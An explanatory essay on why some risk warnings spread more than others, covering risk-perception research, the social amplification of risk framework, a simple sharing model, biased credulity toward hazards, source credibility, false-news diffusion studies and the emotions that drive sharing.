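# Why some risk narratives spread more readily than others

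## What does it mean for a risk narrative to spread?

A risk narrative is a story about a danger, including what could happen, to whom, and often who is to blame. Examples include a newspaper report of a contaminated reservoir, a politician's warning about the other party, and a virologist's warning about a new strain of flu. Some of these stories hold a country's attention for months, while hardly anyone repeats others about hazards that kill far more people. In the 1970s, psychologists began to measure what makes some hazards more frightening than others. In the 1980s, they joined other social scientists to study how concern grows or shrinks as people and institutions pass information on. Social media have since made it possible to count, at least roughly, how many people see a warning and how many forward it. How widely a warning spreads doesn't show whether it is true.

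Tribal fear is fear of a danger that people attribute to a rival political or social group, such as a voter's fear that the other party will rig the next election. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. For example, people could lose control of a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and die out as a result. The categories can overlap because "tribal" describes who gets the blame, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe the size of the harm. Someone who warns that the rival candidate will start a nuclear war is voicing a tribal fear about a catastrophic risk.

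### Five outcomes that "spread" can mean

Suppose someone posts online that a town's reservoir is contaminated. The post's reach is the number of people who encounter it, and sharing occurs when some of them pass it on. Belief occurs when they come to think the water is contaminated. Salience is how important they consider the water compared with their other concerns, such as rents and crime. Action is what they do about it, such as buying a filter or attending a council meeting.

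Any of these can happen without the next. For example, people forward things they think are absurd, and a person may accept that AI could end humanity but still rank it below food prices as a concern.

Reach is hard to measure. View counts overstate it, because a post can appear on a screen without being read, while counts of likes and comments understate it. *The reach of commercially motivated junk news on Facebook* estimated the reach of Dutch junk news from reactions, comments and shares, and warned that its figures were probably too low, because many people see a headline and do nothing.

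The best evidence that the other outcomes don't always change together is an experiment on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they offered participants a tedious task, screening numbers for up to eight pages, and had a tree planted for every page a participant finished.

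A different intervention had the largest effect on each of the first three measures. Making climate change feel close at hand raised belief most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. Arousing negative emotion increased sharing most, by 12.1%. No intervention increased tree planting, and these three appeared to reduce it. Part of the reason may be that participants ran out of patience, since the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five other interventions showed a positive effect on planting. But fatigue cannot easily explain another result. Among people who doubted climate change, the negative-emotion condition raised willingness to share but lowered support for climate policy, so the message would have looked successful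 if only sharing had been measured.

A narrative can also change beliefs while reaching very few people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI rose by 6 percentage points, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged. People who choose to attend such an event may be more willing than most to change their minds, so the effect on a general audience would probably be different. Still, a video with a million views may change its average viewer's estimate by less than this event did.

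### Dread and unfamiliarity

Before asking how a warning travels, one can ask why the danger in it seems large or small in the first place. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues put 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, before members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some participants judged how risky each item was and others how beneficial. All of them then rated every item on nine scales:

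- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- whether the people exposed understand the risk
- whether science understands it
- whether skill or care can control it
- whether it is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people dread it or can think about it calmly
- whether a mishap is likely to be fatal

This is called the psychometric approach to risk because it measures perceived risk with questionnaires. Slovic set it out for a wide scientific readership in *Perception of risk* (1987). Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced them to two, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, gut-level fear, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity,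 which the literature usually calls "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do harm and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored unusually high on both.

Experts and the public often rank hazards differently. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, gives the example of radiation. The public in the United States and elsewhere sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and waste, and more about X-rays and radon.

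Technical analysts and most other people mean different things by risk. An analyst usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, a hazard that kills ten people every year is as bad as one with a yearly chance of one in a thousand of killing ten thousand. Most people disagree because they also care whether the victims had a choice, whether anyone was in control and whether everyone dies at once. Some of this is bias, but some is concern for things that the multiplication leaves out.

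Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The rank order of perceived risks had barely changed in 35 years (the correlation with the original was 0.83), and two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Participants thought the people exposed to nuclear power and X-rays understood the risks about equally well, but they rated nuclear power much higher on the seven-point scale from "kills one at a time" to "kills many at once" (5.97 against 2.01 for X-rays) and on the dread scale (5.28 against 2.49).

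So dread explains most of the difference in that comparison, and other results also link it to perceived risk. Across all 30 hazards, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that more dread went with higher perceived risk, as expected, but hazards high on the unfamiliarity dimension seemed *less* risky. Handguns, a well-understood hazard, were rated the riskiest. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The main dimension in their data looked like dread and correlated strongly with perceived risk (0.82). The second dimension only partly matched the old idea of unfamiliarity. The evidence is therefore weaker for the popular claim that people fear whatever is new and strange than for the claim that they fear what is uncontrollable and deadly.

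Another limit is that these are mostly averages over many people. Sokolowska and Rey (2025) tested 382 participants in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*. They confirmed the two dimensions in the averages but found only modest support for them in individuals' own ratings. A rating of how risky something seems also does not measure whether anybody talked about it.

### From an event to its ripples

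The radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide, and greater public opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain how an event that does little direct harm can have such large effects. They used "amplification" to describe how concern about a risk grows as people and institutions pass on information about it, and "attenuation" to describe how that concern shrinks.

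The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the publication of a worrying report, that produces signals, or pieces of information about the risk. Few people witness the event, so most receive these signals through what Kasperson and colleagues called "amplification stations": the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, friends and co-workers. Each station takes in only some of the signals, interprets them, attaches values to them, checks them against what its own circle thinks, and sends on a new version. A station can therefore strengthen or weaken a signal both when receiving it and when passing it on.

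Four features of the information matter at this stage. The first is volume. Heavy coverage directs attention to a risk whether or not the coverage is accurate, and people tend to believe a statement they hear repeatedly, an idea that later writers developed into the "availability cascade". The second is open dispute among experts, which suggests that nobody understands the hazard. The third is dramatization, such as the report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor. The fourth is symbolism. The phrase "mushroom cloud" in a sentence about nuclear energy brings up associations that statistics cannot undo.

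In response, people judge the risk using mental shortcuts and their own values. Political groups may take it up, after which positions harden. A place or technology may become stigmatized, so that people avoid it. People also consider what the event suggests is coming, which Kasperson and colleagues called its "signal value". A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people read it as a sign that the managers have lost control and that worse is coming. The 1988 paper lists the resignation of a regulator or company official on grounds of conscience as an event with potentially high signal value. People may take such a resignation to mean that those in charge are hiding something.

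Responses have their own effects, which can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. Kasperson and colleagues compared these effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French producers of the same cheese were at first delighted, but then worldwide consumption, including of their cheese, fell by more than 25%. Such effects may include lost sales, new regulation, higher insurance costs, protest or distrust of a related technology, and each can act as a new signal that starts the process again.

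The same stations can also attenuate a risk. The 1988 examples were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens) in peanut butter, all well-documented hazards that drew little public concern. Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could function while attending to every hazard, but it can also be deadly. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a later review of the field, discusses research on the opioid crisis in the United States, where the warning signals grew for years before 2011 while the public response stayed muted and the crisis expanded into a national emergency.

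Critics object that the framework makes few testable predictions, since it can explain a rise in concern after an event as amplification by the stations and a fall as attenuation. Its originators largely concede the point. In 1988 they called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything, and the 2022 review describes it as "a conceptual framework and not a theory". Its defenders answer that a framework can be useful without making predictions, as a guide to which actors and effects an investigator should examine. That seems right, and the opioid researchers similarly found that it helped them organize the history. But someone with two draft warnings cannot use it to predict which will spread further.

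Another criticism is that the word "amplification" implies that experts have the correct level of concern and the public departs from it. The 1988 paper explicitly rejects any division of risk into "true" and "distorted", but the metaphor still suggests one.

### A simple model of sharing

Since the framework comes with no measure of amplification, some researchers simply count how often people retransmit a message. That narrows the question to sharing and reach, and it allows some arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of new people each share reaches, *a* the chance that one of them pays attention, and *s* the chance that an attentive person shares the warning in turn. Then the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces is

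R = n × a × s

The first sharer produces R others on average, they produce R² between them, and so on. When R is below 1 the numbers shrink at every step, and the total, counting the first sharer, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each share puts the warning in front of 100 new people (n = 100), 20% of them attend to it (a = 0.2), and 4% of those pass it on (s = 0.04), then each sharer produces an average of 0.8 new sharers. With R = 0.8, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 sharers. If a better headline raises s by 15%, to 0.046, R becomes 0.92 and the total becomes 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5. The 15% increase in people's readiness to share multiplies the number of sharers by two and a half and raises the number of people reached from 500 to 1,250.

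The gain is that large only because R was already close to 1. If s had started at 0.02, the same 15% improvement would have raised R from 0.4 to 0.46 and the total from about 1.7 sharers to about 1.9. Small differences in emotional charge or wording can therefore seem decisive for one warning and trivial for another. When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because the expected total keeps growing until there are no new people to reach.

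Spread also depends a good deal on luck, which averages hide. If each of the 100 people decides independently, the chance that nobody passes on the first post is about 45% at R = 0.8 and about 40% at R = 0.92. Of two equally good warnings, one may by chance vanish while the other spreads.

The value of s in the example is invented but plausible. In the experiment reported in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants said they would share 11% of true headlines and 7% of false ones. Real rates are probably lower, because participants were only stating their intentions and the researchers had chosen to show them those headlines.

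The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Friends of the first sharer are often friends of the second, so *n*, the number of *new* people, falls as a warning spreads through a community. But as Kasperson and colleagues noted in 2022, likes and reposts feed the algorithms that decide which posts appear at the top of the queue, so a rise in *s* can also raise *n*, and R may then grow by more than 15%. R also changes over time, as people tire of a story or a new event revives it. Finally, the model doesn't account for a single post by a broadcaster or celebrity that reaches millions. R can be close to zero for such a warning, because almost everyone who saw it got it from the same source and told nobody.

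## Must a warning be believed before people pass it on?

People pass on only some of the warnings they pay attention to, and belief partly explains which ones. People believe claims about danger rather easily, and there is a good argument that they should. But forwarding a warning takes almost no effort compared with acting on it, and people forward plenty of things they only half believe.

### The cost of ignoring a real danger

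Suppose a household hears that the town's reservoir is contaminated. Boiling its water for a week would cost $20 in fuel and trouble and eliminate the danger. Drinking contaminated water would cost $1,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

| | Water is contaminated | Water is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the water | $20 | $20 |
| Ignore the warning | $1,000 | $0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the water is contaminated. Ignoring the warning costs *p* × $1,000 on average, while boiling costs $20 either way. Boiling is therefore the cheaper choice whenever *p* is above 20/1,000, or 2%. More generally, if the precaution costs C and the harm costs H, the precaution is worthwhile when

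p > C/H

A household that follows this rule will usually boil water unnecessarily. If it hears ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of being true, nine will probably be false alarms, but it will have spent $200 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. Smoke detectors work on the same principle. Their makers set them to go off over burnt toast because a false alarm is only a nuisance compared with a missed fire, which can kill people.

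The argument weakens as precaution becomes more expensive. If the only safe option were a week in a hotel at $800, the threshold would rise from 2% to 80%, and the household should ignore most warnings. The argument also weakens if the precaution prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, because the threshold then becomes C/(e × H). For a $20 filter that prevents half the harm, the threshold is 4%. If the filter prevents only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold is 200%, so even a household certain of the danger shouldn't buy it. C also includes any harm the precaution does. For example, parents who refuse a vaccine because of a false rumor about side effects leave their child exposed to the disease.

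This argument gives people a reason to act as if a warning were true, but not yet a reason to believe it, since a household can sensibly boil its water while thinking the water is probably fine.

### Readier belief in hazards than in benefits

In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) use natural selection to explain why precaution would lead people to believe warnings. People learn most of what they know from others and often cannot check it. Someone who wrongly believes that a plant is poisonous loses a meal, but someone who wrongly disbelieves it may die. With claims about benefits, neither mistake is consistently worse. If someone reports good hunting in the next valley, wrongly staying at home may be worse or better than a wasted trip, depending on the case. Over many generations, selection should therefore have made people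 readier to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits, a tendency Fessler and colleagues call negatively biased credulity.

To test this, they wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one emphasizing a hazard and the other a benefit. A pair might be that 5% of heart attacks kill and that 95% do not. Volunteers recruited through Craigslist, an American classified-ads website, saw one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true from 1 to 7. In the first study, 202 people gave the hazard versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In the second, with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. The reported effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations) were 0.55 and 0.58, and the result did not depend on any single fact.

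The bias looks real, but it moved belief by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had answered an advertisement for a study called "Truth or Trash?", so they may have been unusually suspicious or unusually interested in news. Evolution is one explanation for the bias. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig, who had already found the same bias in Germany, attributes it to fluency, meaning that people process negative statements more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Fessler and colleagues accept that fluency explains how the bias works and propose evolution as the reason it exists, so the two explanations are compatible. However, the experiments do not test the evolutionary explanation directly.

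If people everywhere believe and remember hazards more readily than benefits, hazards should accumulate in the stories they pass on. Fessler and colleagues first examined 220 popular urban legends from the internet, excluding those about political candidates because campaigns deliberately spread damaging stories about rivals. Seven students who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each legend described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. Across 1,540 judgments on each question, they identified a hazard 1,198 times and a benefit 375 times, a ratio of about three to one.

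They then took 219 supernatural beliefs from ethnographies of 60 cultures, chosen to represent the world's societies, and had six of the same students judge them. The students identified a hazard in 817 of 1,314 judgments and a benefit in 556, a ratio of about one and a half to one. Dangerous spirits and taboos thus outnumber helpful ones, though by a smaller margin than hazards outnumber benefits in the urban legends.

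These counts fit the theory but are weaker evidence for it than the experiments. Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that hazards could outnumber benefits because people notice and remember them better, whether or not they believe them more. The counts also cover only stories that survived. If people invent three stories about hazards for every one about a benefit, the urban legends would show the same ratio even without any bias in belief.

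### Why the person who warns may seem more competent

People may also think better of whoever brings the warning. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, asked Americans recruited online to compare two descriptions of the same product, supposedly written by employees of the business that offered it. The products included a guided trek in the Amazon, a computer program and a recipe for wildebeest stew. The descriptions differed mainly in one sentence. For the trek, one writer mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colorful birds and flowers.

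In the first study, 111 participants took long enough to have read everything. Of these, 73% thought the author who mentioned leeches was more competent, and 22% chose the other. Participants also favored the author who mentioned a danger for the computer program, by 69% to 26%, and for the stew, by 56% to 41%. Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one third, because participants could also answer "don't know". But only about 5% did, so one half is a fairer comparison, and by that standard the result for the stew could be luck.

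Further studies narrowed down the cause. When the rival author mentioned something negative but harmless, such as the poverty of the Amazon region, participants still preferred the one who mentioned leeches, by 71% to 25%. When both descriptions seemed about equally dangerous, the preference disappeared. In another version, 69 participants read the descriptions one after the other and rated each one's usefulness. They rated the first description no higher if it mentioned a danger (5.4 out of 7) than if it did not (5.5). Mentioning a danger helped an author only when participants could compare that author with another. In the last study, the authors who mentioned dangers seemed more competent but less pleasant.

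These vignettes are very different from a warning about a pandemic. The dangers were trivial (the stew might turn bitter), and nobody had to pass anything on. Participants may also have been rewarding candor, since employees who mention a danger in their own company's product are speaking against its commercial interest. The honesty ratings are some evidence against this, because they showed no clear preference for two of the three products, but for the trek, participants rated the author who mentioned leeches as more honest.

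Boyer and Parren also suggest, more speculatively, that false warnings might do so little damage to a reputation because people who heed a warning rarely test it. In the computer example, one author warned that pressing the control keys during installation could damage the hard disk. A user who avoids those keys will never find out whether the disk was in danger, and may go on thinking the author knows about computers.

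### What makes a source credible

Mentioning a danger adds at most a little to people's trust in a source. Expertise matters more, because a water engineer can recognize contamination and most neighbors cannot. Honesty also matters, because an expert can lie, but listeners can only judge how honest the source appears. A source becomes more credible when they speak against their own interest, or when others who have looked into the matter themselves agree.

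All of these affect how much more likely the source would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply the odds they gave the danger beforehand by this ratio.

Suppose the reservoir has a 1 in 200 chance of being contaminated, or odds of 1 to 199. A neighbor who sells water filters tells the household that it is contaminated. If the neighbor would say this 60% of the time when the water is contaminated and 30% of the time when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 2. The warning raises the odds to 2 to 199, a probability of about 1%, which is still below the 2% at which boiling the water is worthwhile.

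Suppose the warning comes from an engineer at the water company, who could lose their job for speaking out. The engineer might give the warning only 20% of the time when the water is bad and 0.2% of the time when it is fine. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the odds become 100 to 199, a probability of about a third. The engineer is less likely than the neighbor to speak up in either case, but the engineer's warning is much better evidence because the engineer has few reasons to give it unless the danger is real. Warnings from employees of AI companies about their own products can gain credibility in the same way.

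Finally, suppose a local doctor reports a number of stomach infections that would be ten times as likely if the water were bad. The odds rise to 1,000 to 199, a probability of about 83%, which would justify even the $800 hotel. But the odds rise this much only if the doctor noticed the infections independently. If the doctor is repeating what the engineer said, the second warning adds almost nothing.

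The numbers are invented, and hardly anyone reasons this way explicitly. Listeners can also misjudge each part of this reasoning. An insider who appears to sacrifice a career may have a better job lined up, and five people who give the same warning may all have heard it from the same person.

### Interesting if true

To test whether people need to believe a warning before they share it, psychologists have asked participants how interesting a news story would be *if it were true*. A report that a common painkiller causes blindness would be very interesting if true, however doubtful it seems. In three preregistered experiments, 904 participants rated true and fake news stories for accuracy and for this kind of interest, and reported how willing they would be to share them. They were more willing to share stories they rated higher on either measure. They thought the fake stories were less accurate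 than the true ones but more interesting if true. On balance, they were still more willing to share the true stories, as were participants in the headline experiment described earlier.

Belief therefore helps, but enough interest can make up for some doubt. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off. Users in the model get more out of sharing very interesting stories, so they sometimes share them even when they are fairly likely to be false. Under some conditions, making false stories less credible makes them more common. Checking only a few stories can also backfire, because users then put more trust in the stories that nobody has flagged. The model's users are idealized, and real ones may be less calculating.

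In *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 4,607 participants and also found that people believed and shared messages for different reasons. The messages came from people and language models, and some were intended to be true and others false. Those intended to be true were more persuasive and more likely to be shared. But persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed, whereas willingness to share it depended mainly on positive emotion and social engagement. However, in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record true and false video messages about news events, and concluded that the senders were wrong to expect their truthful messages to be more persuasive.

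### Do false stories travel farther?

Those experiments seem to conflict with the best-known finding about false news, that it spreads better than true news. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) collected about 126,000 cascades that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. About 3 million people had tweeted these stories more than 4.5 million times. The researchers sorted the stories into true, false and mixed using the verdicts of six fact-checking organizations.

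True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached 1,000 to 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so well-connected accounts don't explain the difference, and removing automated accounts did not change it. After controlling for the characteristics of the account that first posted each story, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

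Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as the explanation. They compared the rumors that about 5,000 users had retweeted with a sample of the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumors differed more than true ones from what the users had already seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise. The researchers do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

This study measured whether stories were true, not whether people believed them, so it doesn't show that credibility is irrelevant online, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Everyone who retweeted a false story may have believed it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry relays an objection from the cultural evolution researcher Alberto Acerbi that the study compared only rumors that somebody later checked, which are a small and unusual part of the news. Fact-checkers pick stories that are in dispute or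 already attracting attention, and they have no reason to check an ordinary report of a football result or a train delay.

Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had three students check a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had investigated, and the results were nearly identical. The fact-checkers' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a rumor-detection algorithm had selected this second set, so it doesn't represent ordinary news either.

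The result can reverse when researchers select different tweets. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked in Birdwatch, a Twitter program later renamed Community Notes. Misleading tweets received about 37% fewer retweets than the others. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found a difference in the same direction both before and after Twitter expanded the program. These samples are no more representative. Volunteers had judged only 872 of the 15,256 tweets not misleading, and they tend to check accounts with many followers. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi sensibly reject the general claim that falsehoods spread faster than the truth, pointing out that the answer depends on how researchers define misinformation.

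Vosoughi and colleagues had found that false cascades were deeper and broader as well as larger, which could mean that false stories spread in a different way from true ones. Another reanalysis, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), compared true and false cascades of the same size and concluded that the two probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how infectious they are. False cascades were still larger overall, and as Ugander explained in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*, a story that reaches many people has to spread broadly, deeply or both.

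In the earlier model of sharing, a difference in how likely people are to share a story produces a larger difference in the total number of sharers. If each sharer of a true story produces 0.5 new sharers on average, the total is 2, counting the first. A false story that people are 70% more likely to share would then produce 0.85 new sharers per sharer and a total of 6.7, more than three times as many.

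### Why people forward warnings they don't act on

The household in the first example should boil its water only if the chance of contamination is above 2%. The threshold for forwarding the warning to a friend can be lower, mostly because the friend will pay for the precaution. Suppose the sender values the time and possible embarrassment of forwarding at $1 and considers only the $1,000 illness the friend might avoid. Forwarding then seems worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. The filter seller's warning, at about 1%, is too weak to justify boiling water but more than strong enough to forward. A sender who also counted the friend's $20 would need a probability of about 2%, but it is easy to overlook a cost someone else pays.

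This helps to explain how a warning can spread widely while few people act on it. People need stronger belief to make a bigger sacrifice, so a credible source matters more for a warning to move house or give up a job than for one they can simply repost.

Even so, belief still matters somewhat when sharing takes only one click. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) examined 237,677 cascades on X (formerly Twitter) and estimated that showing users a community note reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The notes also roughly doubled the odds that users would delete their misleading posts. Some users presumably stopped believing the post, while others may have believed it but not wanted to look foolish. However, the notes often appeared too late, after the early stage when posts spread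 fastest.

Even among falsehoods, implausible claims also spread less than plausible ones. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, analysed Birdwatch volunteers' ratings of 13,732 misleading tweets. After adjusting for the author's number of followers and other factors, tweets that volunteers thought people would easily believe received about three times as many retweets as the rest. Volunteers rated 94% of the tweets believable, so the comparison group was small, and the result doesn't prove that believability caused the retweets. The study also found that tweets rated harmful received 41% fewer retweets, but volunteers were rating the damage a tweet might do, so this doesn't show that people avoid sharing warnings about danger.

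The calculation gives the same result for claims that almost nobody finds plausible. If the sender thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a sea monster in the reservoir, the expected benefit of warning a friend is about a cent, far less than the $1 it costs to forward the message. The sender may still forward it as a joke.

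## Which emotions make people pass a warning on?

People forward joke warnings about sea monsters because they're funny, and feelings are also part of why they forward serious ones. The evidence is mixed on the popular view that bad news travels fastest. One reason is that "bad news" includes both stories that make people furious and stories that make them sad. Another is that people don't always want to send what they like to read.

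### Why anger should travel better than sadness

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how much it readies the body and mind for action). Anger and anxiety are unpleasant and high in arousal. Sadness is just as unpleasant but low in arousal. Awe and amusement are pleasant and high in arousal, while contentment is pleasant but low in arousal.

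Sharing takes a little effort, so people who feel stirred up should do it more. If a post reports that the water company hid for a year that the reservoir was contaminated, readers may get angry, and telling others is one way to act on that anger. A post that says the water could make their children ill tonight may make them anxious enough to check with their neighbors. But if the post says only that an old man has died after drinking the water, they may feel sad and not share it.

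Berger and Milkman (2011) tested this idea with *New York Times* articles in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*. For three months in 2008, their program checked the newspaper's home page every 15 minutes and recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared there and the list of those readers emailed most. About 20% of the articles made the list. Coders who did not know the hypothesis rated 2,566 articles for how much anger, anxiety, sadness and awe they evoked. The analysis adjusted for how long each article had spent in different parts of the home page, how famous its author was, and how useful, interesting and surprising it was.

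An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average (roughly the typical distance from the average) was 34% more likely to make the list, which would raise a 20% chance to about 27%. Anxiety also raised the chance, and sadness lowered it. But awe raised it almost as much as anger, and articles with more positive wording were more likely to make the list overall, which contradicts the popular view.

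Articles differ in ways that no analysis can fully adjust for, so Berger and Milkman also ran small experiments. In one, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. In the version meant to cause more anger, the baggage handlers seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay. In the milder version, the airline was willing to help with the cost. Readers of the first version were much more willing to share the story (5.7 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale) and reported more arousal. In the other experiments, a more amusing story increased willingness to share and a sadder one reduced it. The evidence that arousal caused the difference is weaker, because the samples were tiny and the test of arousal's role in the guitar experiment was only just statistically significant.

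### Disgust in urban legends

In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) studied disgust in urban legends, the supposedly true stories that people tell about a friend of a friend, to find out whether a legend survives because it seems true or useful, or because of the emotion it arouses. In their first study, people were more willing to pass on legends that disgusted them more, even after the researchers adjusted for how true the legends seemed and similar factors.

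For the second study, the researchers wrote milder and stronger versions of the same legends. In one, a man either notices a dead rat in his bottle of soda before he drinks or swallows part of the rat. People preferred to pass on the most disgusting versions. This study is the most convincing of the three because the rest of each story stayed the same. In the third study, legends with more disgusting elements, such as eating something contaminated, appeared on more urban-legend websites. Heath told Stanford Magazine, in *Legendary Subjects*, that people choose these stories because "they punch emotional buttons".

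Disgust may do less to spread other kinds of story. Berger and Milkman found no link between disgust and whether readers emailed an article, though they noted that *New York Times* articles rarely disgust anyone. A warning about rats in a bakery can disgust people far more easily than one about a solar storm.

### Clicking is different from sharing

People have to notice a warning before they can share it, and the feelings that make them click may differ from those that make them share. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, distinguishes three points at which content can have an advantage: when people choose what to attend to, when they remember it, and when they choose what to pass on. The urban-legend experiments concerned the choice of what to pass on.

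The best evidence on clicking comes from Upworthy, an American website whose editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and then analyzed 12,448 of these experiments, which covered about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy showed the headline.

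The effect is small but well established. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the randomization in 22% of the experiments. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left those experiments out. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a separate analysis of the same archive, also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks.

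However, the results for particular emotions differ from those for emailing. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each emotion.

| | Robertson and colleagues: clicks on a headline | Berger and Milkman: chance of making the most-emailed list |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | no clear effect | +34% |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.7% | +21% |
| Sadness | +0.7% | −16% |
| Positive wording | −0.8% | +13% |

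Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because clicking is private and sharing is social. Someone may be curious about a tragedy without wanting to be the person who sends it to friends. This is plausible, but differences in method may also contribute. Robertson and colleagues counted words in headlines, while Berger and Milkman's coders judged the feelings that whole articles evoked. The Upworthy editors changed only the headline, so effects there would probably be smaller than between two unrelated newspaper articles.

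Even among studies of sharing, negative content does not always have an advantage. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found an advantage for negative articles. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), each negative word in posts by American news outlets was associated with 5 to 8% more shares, except among conservative outlets on Facebook, where it was associated with about 2% fewer. But *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined 243,567 tweets about COVID-19 research and found that joyful tweets received about 26% more retweets than tweets with no particular emotion. Fear was the main emotion in 41% of all the tweets studied, so good news may have stood out.

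### Moral contagion

Many warnings accuse someone as well as describing a danger. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* that messages spread further when they express moral emotion, which they called "moral contagion". They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. In each tweet, they counted the words that appeared only in a dictionary of moral words, only in a dictionary of emotional words, or in both, such as "hate". *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) lists other examples from their tweets, including "evil", "shame" and "punish".

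Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with an average of 20% more retweets, after adjustment for the author's number of followers and other factors. The increase was 19% for tweets about gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. The increases multiply, so at the average rate a tweet with three such words would receive about 73% more retweets than one with none. Words that were moral but not emotional made little or no difference.

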